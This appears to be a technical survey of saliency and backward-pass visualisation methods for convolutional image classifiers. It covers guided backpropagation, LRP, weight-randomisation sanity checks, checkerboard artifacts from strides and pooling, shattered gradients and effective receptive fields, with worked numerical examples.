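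They repeated the main comparison on a few other photographs and on a 50-layer ResNet, and got similar results. The ResNet pictures also had a grid-like texture, which they tentatively attribute to its skip connections, the paths that carry values past a group of layers unchanged.

### Whether the picture depends on the chosen unit

For a filter in the middle of a network, the hidden units are more relevant than the outputs. In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tested hidden units by keeping the photograph fixed and changing the unit. They recorded AlexNet's ReLU masks and pooling switches for a photograph of a house, then started the backward pass with each of three signals: a 1 at the unit with the highest response, a 1 at another random unit, and random positive values at all units. They did this for the last pooling layer and the layer of class scores, using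 the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation (which they called DeSaliNet).

The pictures barely differed, particularly those from the class scores. Even the random mixture of units, which corresponds to no filter, produced much the same picture as the most active unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the masks and switches largely determine the pictures, and that the pictures characterise individual units poorly, especially deep ones.

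The main visible difference between the two layers was the size of the area drawn. A unit in the last pooling layer produced a picture limited to its receptive field, which does not depend on training, although the picture could look as if the unit had picked out part of the house. Mahendran and Vedaldi confirmed that the region was the receptive field by randomising the weights in the backward pass, which did not change the extent of the picture. After they brightened the faint areas, the picture covered the full receptive field.

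They also compared eight backward passes for a photograph of a trilobite fossil. These combined four ways of treating the ReLU (no mask, the forward mask, the backward mask or both) with two ways of undoing pooling (using the switches or putting every value in the centre of its window). The fossil's edges appeared only with the backward mask, which removes negative backward signals. Adding the forward mask made them sharper, and using the switches improved the picture slightly. With both masks, the fossil was still clear without the switches, which fits the explanation that the active ReLUs already hold enough information to redraw it.

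A second network was trained to rebuild images from the first network's output, to test how much information the masks and switches hold. When it also received both masks and switches, its squared error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone. The switches therefore help a trained network rebuild an image more than the masks do, although the masks matter more for the sharpness of a picture produced by the backward pass.

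Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the information in the masks and switches to phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase gives the position of each wave and the amplitude gives its strength. If one keeps the phases and randomises the amplitudes, the edges of the original image remain recognisable. Masks and switches similarly record where filters responded but not how strongly.

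Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding for the gradient seems to contradict that of Nie and colleagues, who found that the gradient changes greatly with the output. But the two groups compared different features of it. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged a few pictures by eye, and the gradient's fuzzy patch on the object can keep its shape while its fine grain changes completely. Nie and colleagues calculated pixel-by-pixel distances, which are sensitive to the grain.

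A picture that is insensitive to the choice of unit can still contain information about the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the pictures as starting points for a program that separates an object from its background, and tested it on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known outlines. They measured the overlap between the program's outline and the true one as a percentage of the total area covered by the two. With VGG-16, the gradient and guided backpropagation both reached about 56%, the deconvnet 48%, and a fixed blurred spot used instead of a picture 46%. More than half of the object categories were not among the classes the network had learned. The gradient and guided pictures therefore show which parts of a photograph the network treats as an object, but this information comes from the forward pass and is available whichever unit one selects.

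### A more general explanation and a defence

The proof by Nie and colleagues requires weights drawn from a bell curve. Zheng and colleagues require only that the weights be isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Their account also covers RectGrad and several other modified backward rules. Weights drawn independently from one bell curve are isotropic, but so are weights from many other distributions, such as filters of equal length spread evenly around a circle.

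For example, with eight filters of length 1 spaced 45° apart, a patch at 10° activates the four at −45°, 0°, 45° and 90°. Their sum is (2.41, 1), which lies at 22.5°, only 12.5° from the patch. For any patch, the sum of the active filters is at most 22.5° away. This only requires filters on all sides of the patch, and they need not be random. In a deep network, this alignment happens layer by layer.

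Zheng and colleagues tested their account by comparing weights on a ring with uniformly distributed weights, by removing weights, and by comparing large activations with small ones. In the geometric example, removing the filter at −45° leaves three active filters that add up to an arrow at 45°, which is 35° from the patch, so an uneven set of filters should recover the image less well.

Filters with large activations should recover the patch better than those with small ones, because they point more directly at it. If filters of length 1 are spread evenly around a circle, the average of those within 45° of the patch has a length of 0.90, while the average of those between 45° and 90° has a length of only 0.37, because more of each filter points sideways and cancels out. With few filters, random errors can easily hide an average that short. This also suggests why RectGrad, which keeps only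 the largest products of signal and response, can produce clear pictures from few units.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the pictures are useful even though they recover the image, because they show the input information the network used. The experiments give this some support. A trained network's guided picture leaves out background that a random network's picture includes, so it reflects what training has made the filters ignore. *VITAL* (2025) uses guided backpropagation to estimate how much a network's internal features contribute to a class. It then gives the more relevant features more weight when it builds an image to represent that class, which reduces the background in the image.

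However, "used" is too strong a word for a single unit. A pattern that activates filters in the lower layers reaches the unit, but it may have no effect on the unit's response or may reduce it. The unit that subtracts the responses of two identical filters is unaffected by their pattern, yet guided backpropagation draws it. The reply is more convincing as a claim about which parts of the image pass through the network as a whole.

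### What this means for a middle-layer filter

The proof also applies to a middle-layer unit in a random network. In VGG-16, a second-layer unit has 64 weights at each of nine positions, one for each first-layer filter. These weights replace the output weights V in the proof, and on average half of them are positive. Guided backpropagation should therefore redraw the part of the image inside the unit's receptive field. The copy is rougher with only 64 filters, since the formula for one patch gives a cosine of 0.44 before any overlap between patches.

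Training can make a middle-layer filter more selective than the proof assumes. If a unit depends on only a few of the filters below it, little averaging occurs, and the picture shows those few filters. In the two-dimensional example, a unit with a positive weight only for the 45° filter would have the picture (0.71, 0.71) for every patch that activates this filter. The picture would then correctly describe the unit's weights instead of copying the patch. Some middle-layer filters do have such specific weights, such as the car filter in InceptionV1, with windows in its upper positions and wheels in its lower ones.

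The number of layers between the unit and the pixels also matters. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) replaced the signal at the top of a network with two unrelated random signals, followed both down to the image, and calculated the cosine between them at each position in each layer. They tested VGG-16, a 50-layer ResNet and a small network on 200 photographs. With guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, the two signals became more alike on the way down, until their cosine was at least 0.99. With gradient times input, they did not converge in this way.

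A signal from a middle-layer filter passes back through fewer layers than one from a class score, so it has less opportunity to lose information about which filter it came from. This fits Mahendran and Vedaldi's observation that the pictures differed least for the deepest units. The strongest results come from class scores, so they probably overstate the problem for a filter in the second or third layer. They are a better guide to the last convolutional layers, where Mahendran and Vedaldi also found little difference between units.

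There is much less evidence for hidden units than for classes. Nie and colleagues used 10,000 photographs but measured only the outputs, and Mahendran and Vedaldi judged a small number of examples by eye. *Striving for Simplicity* had recommended guided backpropagation for both intermediate and final layers, but it did not compare different units on the same photograph.

To find out which details in a guided picture are specific to one filter, one can keep the photograph and the position fixed and make guided pictures for several other filters in the same layer, including some that respond weakly, and for a random positive mixture of them all. Only detail that is specific to the chosen filter's picture is evidence about that filter. Using a different photograph for each filter would defeat the purpose, because a photograph that strongly activates a dog-face filter will usually contain a dog's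 face, and a copy of it would look like a successful visualisation.

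## What happens to the pictures when weights are randomised

An edge detector's output can look much like a saliency map, even though it uses no neural network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore proposed a test that does not depend on how convincing a picture looks. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and made the picture again from the same photograph. If the picture stays the same, it cannot be showing anything the network had learned.

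A picture that changes when the weights are randomised is weaker evidence about a method than one that stays the same, because a method's output can depend on the weights without describing them correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats passing the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient.

### Three ways to randomise

The cascading version starts with the layer that produces the class scores and works down, randomising one layer or block at a time until no trained weights remain. For Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, this took 17 steps. The layer-by-layer version randomises a single layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, which shows how much the picture depends on that layer alone.

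The random-label version trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so a handwritten 3 may have the label 7. Large networks can memorise such labels. Those trained by Adebayo and colleagues gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method shows how images relate to classes, its pictures from this network should differ from those from a normally trained one.

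The pictures were compared using four measures. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each picture by value and measures how well the two orders agree. One version keeps the pixels' signs and the other uses their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, contrast and shared pattern of small windows in the two pictures. The fourth measure compares the directions of edges in blocks of 16×16 pixels. All four are close to 0 for unrelated pictures. The averages were within 0.002 of zero when the gradient maps of 50 photographs were compared with random noise.

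The rank correlation can change sign depending on whether it is calculated from signed or absolute values. The gradient in the five-pixel example was (2, −1, −2, 1, 0). If randomisation reversed every sign, the correlation would be −1 with signed values and 1 with absolute values.

### Which pictures changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM's coarse maps both changed when the weights were randomised. The result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure, because its maps had about as high an SSIM as the guided pictures.

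The pictures from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change at any stage of the cascade, partly because of a bug in the code. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that the bug kept both methods' pictures identical when the cascade reached the early layers. In their own experiments, guided pictures still did not change after they randomised the last layer. These results support the conclusion that guided pictures do not depend on the later layers, but not the broader claim that they do not depend on any of the weights. This agrees with the experiments on a partly trained VGG-16, where the early filters had the largest effect on the picture.

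For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the bird's outline after several blocks had random weights. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline comes from the photograph, since both methods multiply by the pixel values.

With random labels, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided pictures changed too, but they still had positive values across most of a digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as sensible explanations.

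Although the gradient passed the randomisation test, it can also show edges without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one random 3×3 filter and a ReLU, then sums all the responses. Its output is the summed response of a single channel. Each pixel feeds into nine units, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights connecting it to the active ones. In an evenly lit area, the nine units are all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, only some are active, and the gradient changes. A gradient picture of a channel's summed response can therefore outline an object even if the filter is random.

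### Backward rules that ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to more backward rules, using the same images and networks as in their experiment with two random signals. The smallest network had six layers and was trained on CIFAR-10.

Besides guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and RectGrad, the tests covered PatternAttribution, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the value of an output and divides it among the units in the layer below according to their contributions, then divides each share again until it reaches the pixels. The tests also included Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, which use versions of the same rule.

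DeepLIFT was the only modified rule whose maps clearly depended on the later layers. Maps from most of the others had an SSIM close to 1 even when the cascading randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Replacing the correct class with a random one also left these maps almost identical, while maps from methods such as the gradient had an SSIM of 0.4 to 0.8. Some LRP settings that give negative contributions a large weight lost less information, but their maps were noisy.

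### Why positive weights erase the signal

The simplest LRP rule passes relevance only to inputs that contribute positively. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit's response, they get 3/4, 1/4 and 0 of the unit's relevance. The backward pass therefore multiplies the starting signal by a chain of matrices, one per layer, that have no negative entries.

Suppose that every layer has two units and the matrix

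```
3   1
1   3
```

The signal (1, 0) selects the first unit in the top layer and (0, 1) selects the second. After each further layer, the two signals become more alike:

| Layers passed | Signal from the first unit | Signal from the second unit | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.60 |
| 2 | (10, 6) | (6, 10) | 0.88 |
| 3 | (36, 28) | (28, 36) | 0.97 |
| 4 | (136, 120) | (120, 136) | 0.99 |

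Each new signal is a mixture of the two in the row above, with positive weights. The first signal in the second row, for example, is 3×(3, 1) + 1×(1, 3). A positive mixture of two signals points in a direction between them, so the angle between the signals shrinks at every layer. If the 1 in the top row of the matrix were −1, the signals would stay at right angles, and after four layers they would be (28, 96) and (−96, 28).

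Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. Every signal that enters at the top then produces a result with the same direction, differing only in strength or sign. Rescaling the picture for display removes the difference in strength. The proof assumes that the matrices approach a limit, and it excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. An exclusion is necessary because the identity matrix, for example, has no negative entries but passes every signal on unchanged.

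Real networks have few layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, the signals differed only by rounding error after seven multiplications, even with half the entries set to zero.

Convolutions slow this convergence because distant positions share no inputs, so the signals converge separately at each position. A unit can still make one part of the picture brighter than another, but it has little influence on the pattern within each part.

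The theorem covers the positive LRP rule, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. It does not cover guided backpropagation, which uses both positive and negative weights and then removes negative signals. The signals it removes depend on the starting signal, so no fixed matrix describes the pass. For example, suppose two units send signals of 2 and −3 back to the same response. Applying the rule to each signal separately leaves 2 and 0, which add up to 2, but applying it to their sum, −1, leaves 0. For guided backpropagation, Sixt and colleagues therefore rely on the recovery proof by Nie and colleagues and on measurements.

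DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its positive and negative signals influence each other. It passes back differences from a reference input, such as a blank image, and a negative weight turns a positive difference into a negative one. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's signals converged as well.

### Measuring the loss

The experiment with two random signals used a measure called cosine similarity convergence. It gives the amount of the starting signal that a backward pass loses, whether or not the theorem applies. If the two signals enter at a layer k and arrive at a lower layer as a and b, the measure is their cosine,

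a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Sixt and colleagues used five random signals per image and reported the median.

For the positive LRP rule, the measure exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The measure also rises sharply at the pixels, where two signals can differ in fewer ways because each position has only three channels.

### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a different test reverses the ranking. They replaced the 30 image regions that scored highest in each map with blurred copies and measured how far the network's class score fell, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The score fell considerably further when the regions were chosen by guided backpropagation or several LRP rules than when they were chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated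 gradients.

Some of these researchers helped develop LRP, which does badly in randomisation tests, but readers can check their arguments independently. Their blurring test supports using guided backpropagation to find important regions. The blurred squares were 8 or 15 pixels wide, too large to test the lines within a region. A picture that copied the outline of the main object could also do well on this test.

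Their first argument is that noise lowers the similarity score. SSIM depends on the covariance of two pictures, which measures whether they tend to be bright in the same places. Two independent noise pictures have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is also about zero. A method that drew new noise for each network would therefore get the best possible score, although it would explain nothing. The grain in a gradient lowers its similarity score in the same way, so one can't tell how much of the change comes from the weights.

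The second argument is that some of the network survives the randomisation. When only the upper layers are random, the lower filters respond to the photograph exactly as before. If they ignore the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it, and an accurate picture should leave it blank both before and after. Strong responses also tend to stay influential. Take a group of strong responses and an equally large group of responses at most a tenth as strong, and give all of them random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's is at least as large is

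arctan(1/10)/π ≈ 3%.

If the strong responses are only three times as strong, the probability is about 10%. Binder and colleagues prove the general result for a single unit. For a whole network, they show examples in which LRP still highlighted the same faces, hats and outlines of fish after they randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards.

Skip connections have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a 34-layer ResNet, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so an accurate picture should hardly have changed.

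These arguments explain why a good picture may keep some of its structure. They do not justify an SSIM close to 1 between the pictures for two different classes, because a picture of a class score should contain something specific to that class. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change with the model, but they object to ranking methods by how much their pictures change.

The test result also depends on how researchers prepare the maps. Binder and colleagues cite work by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients passes the test when the maps keep their signs.

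The result can also depend on the task. ImageNet photographs usually show one centred object, so a random network and a trained one may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, created tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet to name the object that belonged to a particular group of five classes. The guided pictures and gradient maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those from a random network highlighted both objects.

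Guided backpropagation therefore passes the test on some tasks. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and they compared the trained network with one that was random throughout. Training could have made the early or middle filters unresponsive to the baboon, so their result is compatible with the finding that guided pictures do not depend on the last layers.

### A test with known answers

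Yona and Greenfeld knew which object mattered because they had designed the task. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) use the same idea on a much larger scale in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They object that randomisation tests use a damaged network instead of the one people will use, and do not directly measure the quality of an explanation for a real prediction.

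CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 computer-generated images, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network answers questions about them, such as the colour of the small metal cube. The dataset includes 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve comparing or counting several objects. The program that creates the questions also records which pixels belong to the relevant objects.

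Two scores measure whether a map highlights the pixels of the right object. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies on those pixels. If the total is 50 and 40 of it is on the object, the score is 0.8. If the object contains n pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's n brightest pixels that lie on the object.

Each image comes with many questions, so a method that redraws the image should do badly. If an image contains five equally large and vivid objects and only one is relevant to the question, its map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.2. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods in this way, using a trained network and unaltered images. Some of their findings contradicted earlier comparisons.

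The scores are meaningful only if the network uses the object named in the question, which is a reasonable assumption here because the plain background gives no clues. They do not measure whether a map shows the right details of the object. The dataset also has no correct region for a filter inside the network, because it defines correct regions only for questions.

### Randomisation tests in 2026

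Researchers continue to use the test, often with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses randomisation of VGG-16's last three layers only as a complementary check. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies the cascade to a network that recognises crop diseases. The table gives the average rank correlation between the original and new maps for 40 images of apple plants:

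| Random part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Down to block 14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Down to block 10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Down to block 6 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's maps changed little until the randomisation reached the middle blocks. *FedXCrop* counts this as a partial failure and attributes it to low-level structure in the image. The strong responses that Binder and colleagues describe as surviving randomisation could also contribute. Whatever the cause, averaging out the gradient's noise does not guarantee that the map depends on the last layers.

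The choice of measure remains a problem because different measures can disagree. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests maps from a transformer and finds that, for one map, the highest-scoring tenths of the trained and random versions have an overlap of 0.109, about what chance would produce. The cosine similarity between the same two versions is 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but it is high because both are smooth and have no negative values.

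*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes that signals take through the network instead of comparing the final maps. The routes distinguish trained networks from random ones even where their maps look alike, so a backward pass can depend on the weights in ways that are no longer visible in the final map.

### Testing a filter in layer l

Weight-randomisation tests mostly concern class scores. For a filter in layer l, randomising from the top is pointless, because the formula for the filter's input gradient contains only the weights of layer l and the layers below. Randomising VGG-16's later layers, for example, would leave the picture of a third-layer filter exactly the same with every backward rule, and this would not be a fault in any of the rules. A test for a filter should instead randomise layer l and the layers below it.

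The most informative first step is to randomise only the filter's own weights. The masks and switches below it stay the same, so any difference in the picture comes from the filter. The comparison should use the same position in the feature map and start from the response before the ReLU, since a random filter may not respond to the photograph at all.

In the five-pixel example, the second-layer filter was (2, −1, 1). Suppose that randomisation changes it to (1, −3, 2):

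| | Original filter | Random filter | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response before the ReLU | 1 | −2 | |
| Gradient | 2, −1, −2, 1, 0 | 1, −3, −1, 3, 0 | 0.71 |
| Deconvnet | 2, 0, −1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, −2 | 0.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2, 0, −2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Only the original filter responds to the image, but its guided picture is identical to the random filter's after rescaling. Here the guided picture shows only that both filters give the first response a positive weight.

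Randomising the filter's weights is almost the same as measuring cosine similarity convergence from just below layer l, because the weights are the signal that enters there. Sixt and colleagues define this measure for any starting layer, but their main results start from the final layer.

The next step is to randomise the lower layers as well. The picture will then probably change with any method, because the pass draws it with first-layer filters that are now random, so the change reveals little about the chosen filter. Randomising from the bottom up is an established variant, as the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes, and Adebayo and colleagues include an example in their appendix. Binder and colleagues suggest that the bottom-up order may be more meaningful than the top-down one, because it removes the strongly active features that otherwise survive.

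No published study seems to test pictures of intermediate filters by randomising layer l and the layers below it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) tests a method that alters a photograph to increase a chosen response, but it randomises layers cumulatively from the top and uses class scores. As more layers were randomised, the alterations stopped leading towards the intended bird species and seemed to follow random targets.

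This test would need several random versions of each filter, since a single one may happen to resemble the original. Because of the noise problem, an unchanged picture would also be more informative than a changed one. If a guided picture stays the same for most of the random filters, it does not describe the trained one, but a grainy gradient may change completely without showing anything useful about the trained or random filters.

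## Patterns caused by stride and pooling

Some of the grain in a gradient comes from the layout of the layers, regardless of their weights. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* how a transposed convolution can add a regular grid to an image. They mainly discuss image-generating networks, but point out that the backward pass of a convolutional layer can produce the same grid. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation use the same transposed convolutions, so their images can show the grid too.

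### Counting the overlaps

Take a row of seven pixels and a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2. The filter fits in three positions, and the third and fifth pixels each lie under two of them. A filter four pixels wide with the same stride fits in three positions on a row of eight pixels:

```
             width 3, stride 2      width 4, stride 2
position 1   x x x . . . .          x x x x . . . .
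position 2   . . x x x . .          . . x x x x . .
position 3   . . . . x x x          . . . . x x x x
count        1 1 2 1 2 1 1          1 1 2 2 2 2 1 1
```

Suppose every weight is 1 and the backward signal is 1 at all three units. Each pixel's gradient then equals the number of units whose filters cover it. The wider filter gives an even gradient except at the ends, while the narrower one gives alternating values. The overlap is uneven whenever the filter's width is not divisible by the stride.

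In two dimensions, the counts for the row and the column multiply. For a 3×3 filter with a stride of 2 on 7×7 pixels, the gradient is

```
1 1 2 1 2 1 1
1 1 2 1 2 1 1
2 2 4 2 4 2 2
1 1 2 1 2 1 1
2 2 4 2 4 2 2
1 1 2 1 2 1 1
1 1 2 1 2 1 1
```

A uniform backward signal has produced a checkerboard in which some pixels have four times the gradient of others nearby. Larger filters are usually less uneven. AlexNet's first layer has filters of width 11 and a stride of 4, so the counts along a row repeat 3, 3, 3, 2, and the two-dimensional counts range from 4 to 9. A 1×1 filter with a stride of 2 passes the signal to only one pixel in four. ResNets use such filters in some of their skip connections, which may help explain the grid-like texture that Nie and colleagues saw in their ResNet pictures.

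Real filters have unequal weights, which can remove the grid or create one. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, every second interior pixel gets the sum of the first and third weights, and the pixels in between get the second weight. The filter (1, 2, 1) therefore gives 1 2 2 2 2 2 1, which is even except at the ends. The filter (3, 1, 1, 1) gives an uneven 3 1 4 2 4 2 1 1, although its width is divisible by the stride. Odena and colleagues report that image-generating networks with uneven overlap have difficulty learning weights that avoid the pattern completely, and that networks with even overlap often learn weights that cause it.

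Other layers change the pattern further. A layer with a stride of 1 and three equal weights turns the alternating pattern 1 2 1 2 into 4 5 4 5, which is much less uneven. Several strided layers can compound the unevenness and add grids of different sizes.

The visualisation of a single unit in the lowest strided layer shows no grid, because it contains only one copy of the unit's filter. A grid appears when the unit is in a deeper layer, because its signal then reaches many positions in the strided layers below, or when the backward pass starts from every unit in a feature map.

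### Two ways to read the grid

The grid correctly measures how much each pixel affects the summed response. In the seven-pixel example, brightening the third pixel by 0.1 raises the summed response by 0.2, while brightening the fourth by the same amount raises it by only 0.1. But the grid is misleading as a picture of what the filter detects. The filter (1, 1, 1) responds to brightness anywhere in its window, and the third pixel matters more only because two windows cover it. Odena and colleagues describe the network as more sensitive to some pixels than to others "for no good reason".

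Moving the photograph one pixel to the side distinguishes the grid from the content, because a pattern that belongs to the object moves with it while the grid stays fixed to the frame. This is consistent with Odena and colleagues' observations of DeepDream, a program that alters a photograph through repeated gradient steps. The patterns were severe when the network stayed in the same position over the photograph and weaker when it moved at each step.

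Odena and colleagues also found the effect when they trained a generator to make images and a discriminator to distinguish those images from photographs. The generator is trained using the discriminator's gradient with respect to the image. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary convolution in the first layer, the pattern was very mild. They judged only a few examples, and did so by eye, but they changed only the discriminator, which supplied the gradient.

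### Max pooling and fine grain

Max pooling passes a window's whole gradient back to the position of the maximum, so with 2×2 windows and a stride of 2, three of every four positions receive none. The pattern is irregular because the maximum can be in any of the four positions. Odena and colleagues believe this causes a less organised grain that they saw alongside the checkerboard.

With max pooling, the backward signal also jumps when the maximum changes position. If a window containing 4 and 3.9 receives a signal of 5, all of it goes to the first position. Raising the second value by 0.2 sends it all to the second position instead, although the pooled value rises only from 4 to 4.1. Average pooling would give each position 2.5 in both cases.

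In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured this grain with a Fourier transform, which represents fine grain as high frequencies, or waves that repeat every few pixels. They averaged the strength of each frequency over the maps for 1,000 images. Gradient-based maps had stronger high frequencies than maps from methods that alter parts of the image and rerun the network.

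They then followed the gradient backwards through a 50-layer ResNet. The high frequencies increased abruptly at each max pooling layer between blocks and stayed fairly constant within a block. An untrained network behaved in almost the same way, so the increase does not depend on training. The increase was much smaller in a version with average pooling, but that version also used average pooling in place of the strided convolutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of max pooling.

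The results for VGG-16 are clearer because all of its convolutions have a stride of 1. The high frequencies again increased sharply at the max pooling layers, and average pooling reduced them. Max pooling with a stride of 1 produced less grain than the usual stride of 2, while a stride of 4 produced about as much as 2. The grain therefore seems to come from the combination of taking the maximum and skipping positions. The ReLU also contributes, since Mehrpanah and colleagues reduced the grain by rounding off its corner.

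To find out whether the grain matters, Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the network's output changes with the image. The error was close to that of the full gradient and well below that of a shuffled gradient, random noise or a gradient of zero. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative, but this conclusion depends on which image changes one tests. The filtered gradient predicts no effect for a change that consists only of fine grain, yet the checkerboard example shows that such a change can affect the output.

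### Shattered gradients

Depth makes the gradient less stable from one image to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in networks that take one number and return another, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights. They calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

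Their proof counts routes through the network. A gradient is a sum over all routes from the input to the output, and each route contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are active. Take two inputs for which half of the units in each layer are active, with a quarter active for both. Half of the units that are active for the first input are then also active for the second. A route through L layers that is active for the first input therefore has a probability of 1/2ᴸ of being active for the second. Different routes have uncorrelated weights, so only the shared routes make the two gradients similar, and the correlation between them is

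1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

Skip connections slow this decline to (3/4)ᴸ. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For a 100-layer residual network, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each block's contribution by 0.1. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same trend in convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 photographs. Without skip connections, the gradients came to resemble random noise much faster as depth increased.

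"White noise" here describes the differences between inputs, not between the pixels of one picture, so a gradient could look smooth and be unrelated to the gradient for the next photograph. The proof also covers only random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to diminish during training.

Smilkov and colleagues found that a trained network's gradient can still change sharply between images that look identical. Two such images share far more active units than the proof assumes. If 95% of the active units in each layer stay active, the same calculation gives a correlation between the two gradients of 0.60 after 10 layers and 0.08 after 50. A gradient picture of a very deep filter may therefore describe one exact photograph but be a poor guide to near copies of it.

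### Why the centre is brightest

The layout of the layers also affects the overall brightness of a picture, because pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field are connected to the unit by more paths through the network than pixels near the edges. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* calculates how quickly a pixel's influence fades towards the edges.

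A route from the unit to a pixel takes one step per layer, and with a filter of width k each step has k possible directions. The number of routes to a pixel is therefore the number of ways in which n steps can add up to its distance from the centre. As with the total of many dice, these numbers form a bell curve. If all the weights are equal and the stride is 1, its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1)/12).

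This grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows in direct proportion to it. For 3-wide filters, the part within two standard deviations of the centre takes up a shrinking share of the field:

| Layers | Receptive field (pixels) | Within two standard deviations (pixels) | Share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 7 | 66% |
| 20 | 41 | 15 | 36% |
| 80 | 161 | 29 | 18% |

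Luo and colleagues confirmed the trend in artificial networks, including some with random weights and ReLUs. They also trained a residual network to label the parts of street scenes. Units in its top convolutional layer had a receptive field of 505×505 pixels, but only a much smaller area had noticeable influence. Training widened this area from about 100 pixels across to almost 150.

A gradient picture is therefore likely to be bright in the middle and faint at the edges even if the filter has no preference for the centre. Averaging over many images shows how much of the brightness does not depend on image content. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes an average that removes the negative values from each gradient and adds up the rest. A bright spot in the gradient picture for a single photograph is more informative if it stands out from this average.

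### Which pixels a feature-map position depends on

In a single photograph, the area that influences a unit may not surround the unit's own position. Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this in *FAME* because Grad-CAM stretches a small map over the whole photograph, which assumes that each position in the map describes the pixels beneath it. They chose one position in the 7×7 map of a network's last convolutional layer and changed the photograph in 500 small gradient steps to bring every channel's response at that position towards zero. The size of the change at each pixel, after some blurring, shows where the responses came from.

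For a photograph of a bear, some positions in a 101-layer ResNet depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In face-recognition networks, each position in a shallower network's map corresponded to a fairly fixed area of the face, but positions at the top of the deeper networks' maps depended on the middle of the face.

This is consistent with the bell curve, which describes an average over many inputs. The ReLUs that are active for a particular photograph can shift the influence to one side. But Zhang and Günther show only a few examples and do not measure the shift. They also rescale each map by its own maximum, which can make a weak influence look strong.

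They conclude that methods like Grad-CAM are unreliable, but their measurements on 5,000 ImageNet photographs suggest a smaller problem. At the most generous threshold, Grad-CAM's maps had a 38.8% overlap with the object's true location, compared with 46.1% for their own method. Removing the top 10% of pixels damaged the prediction more when their method chose the pixels, but removing the top 50% damaged it slightly more when Grad-CAM chose them.

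### Remedies that change only the picture

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the photograph without changing the network. In the window with 4 and 3.9, enough noise makes each value the maximum in about half of the copies, so on average each gets about half of the signal. Averaging therefore smooths out the jumps at max pooling layers and ReLUs.

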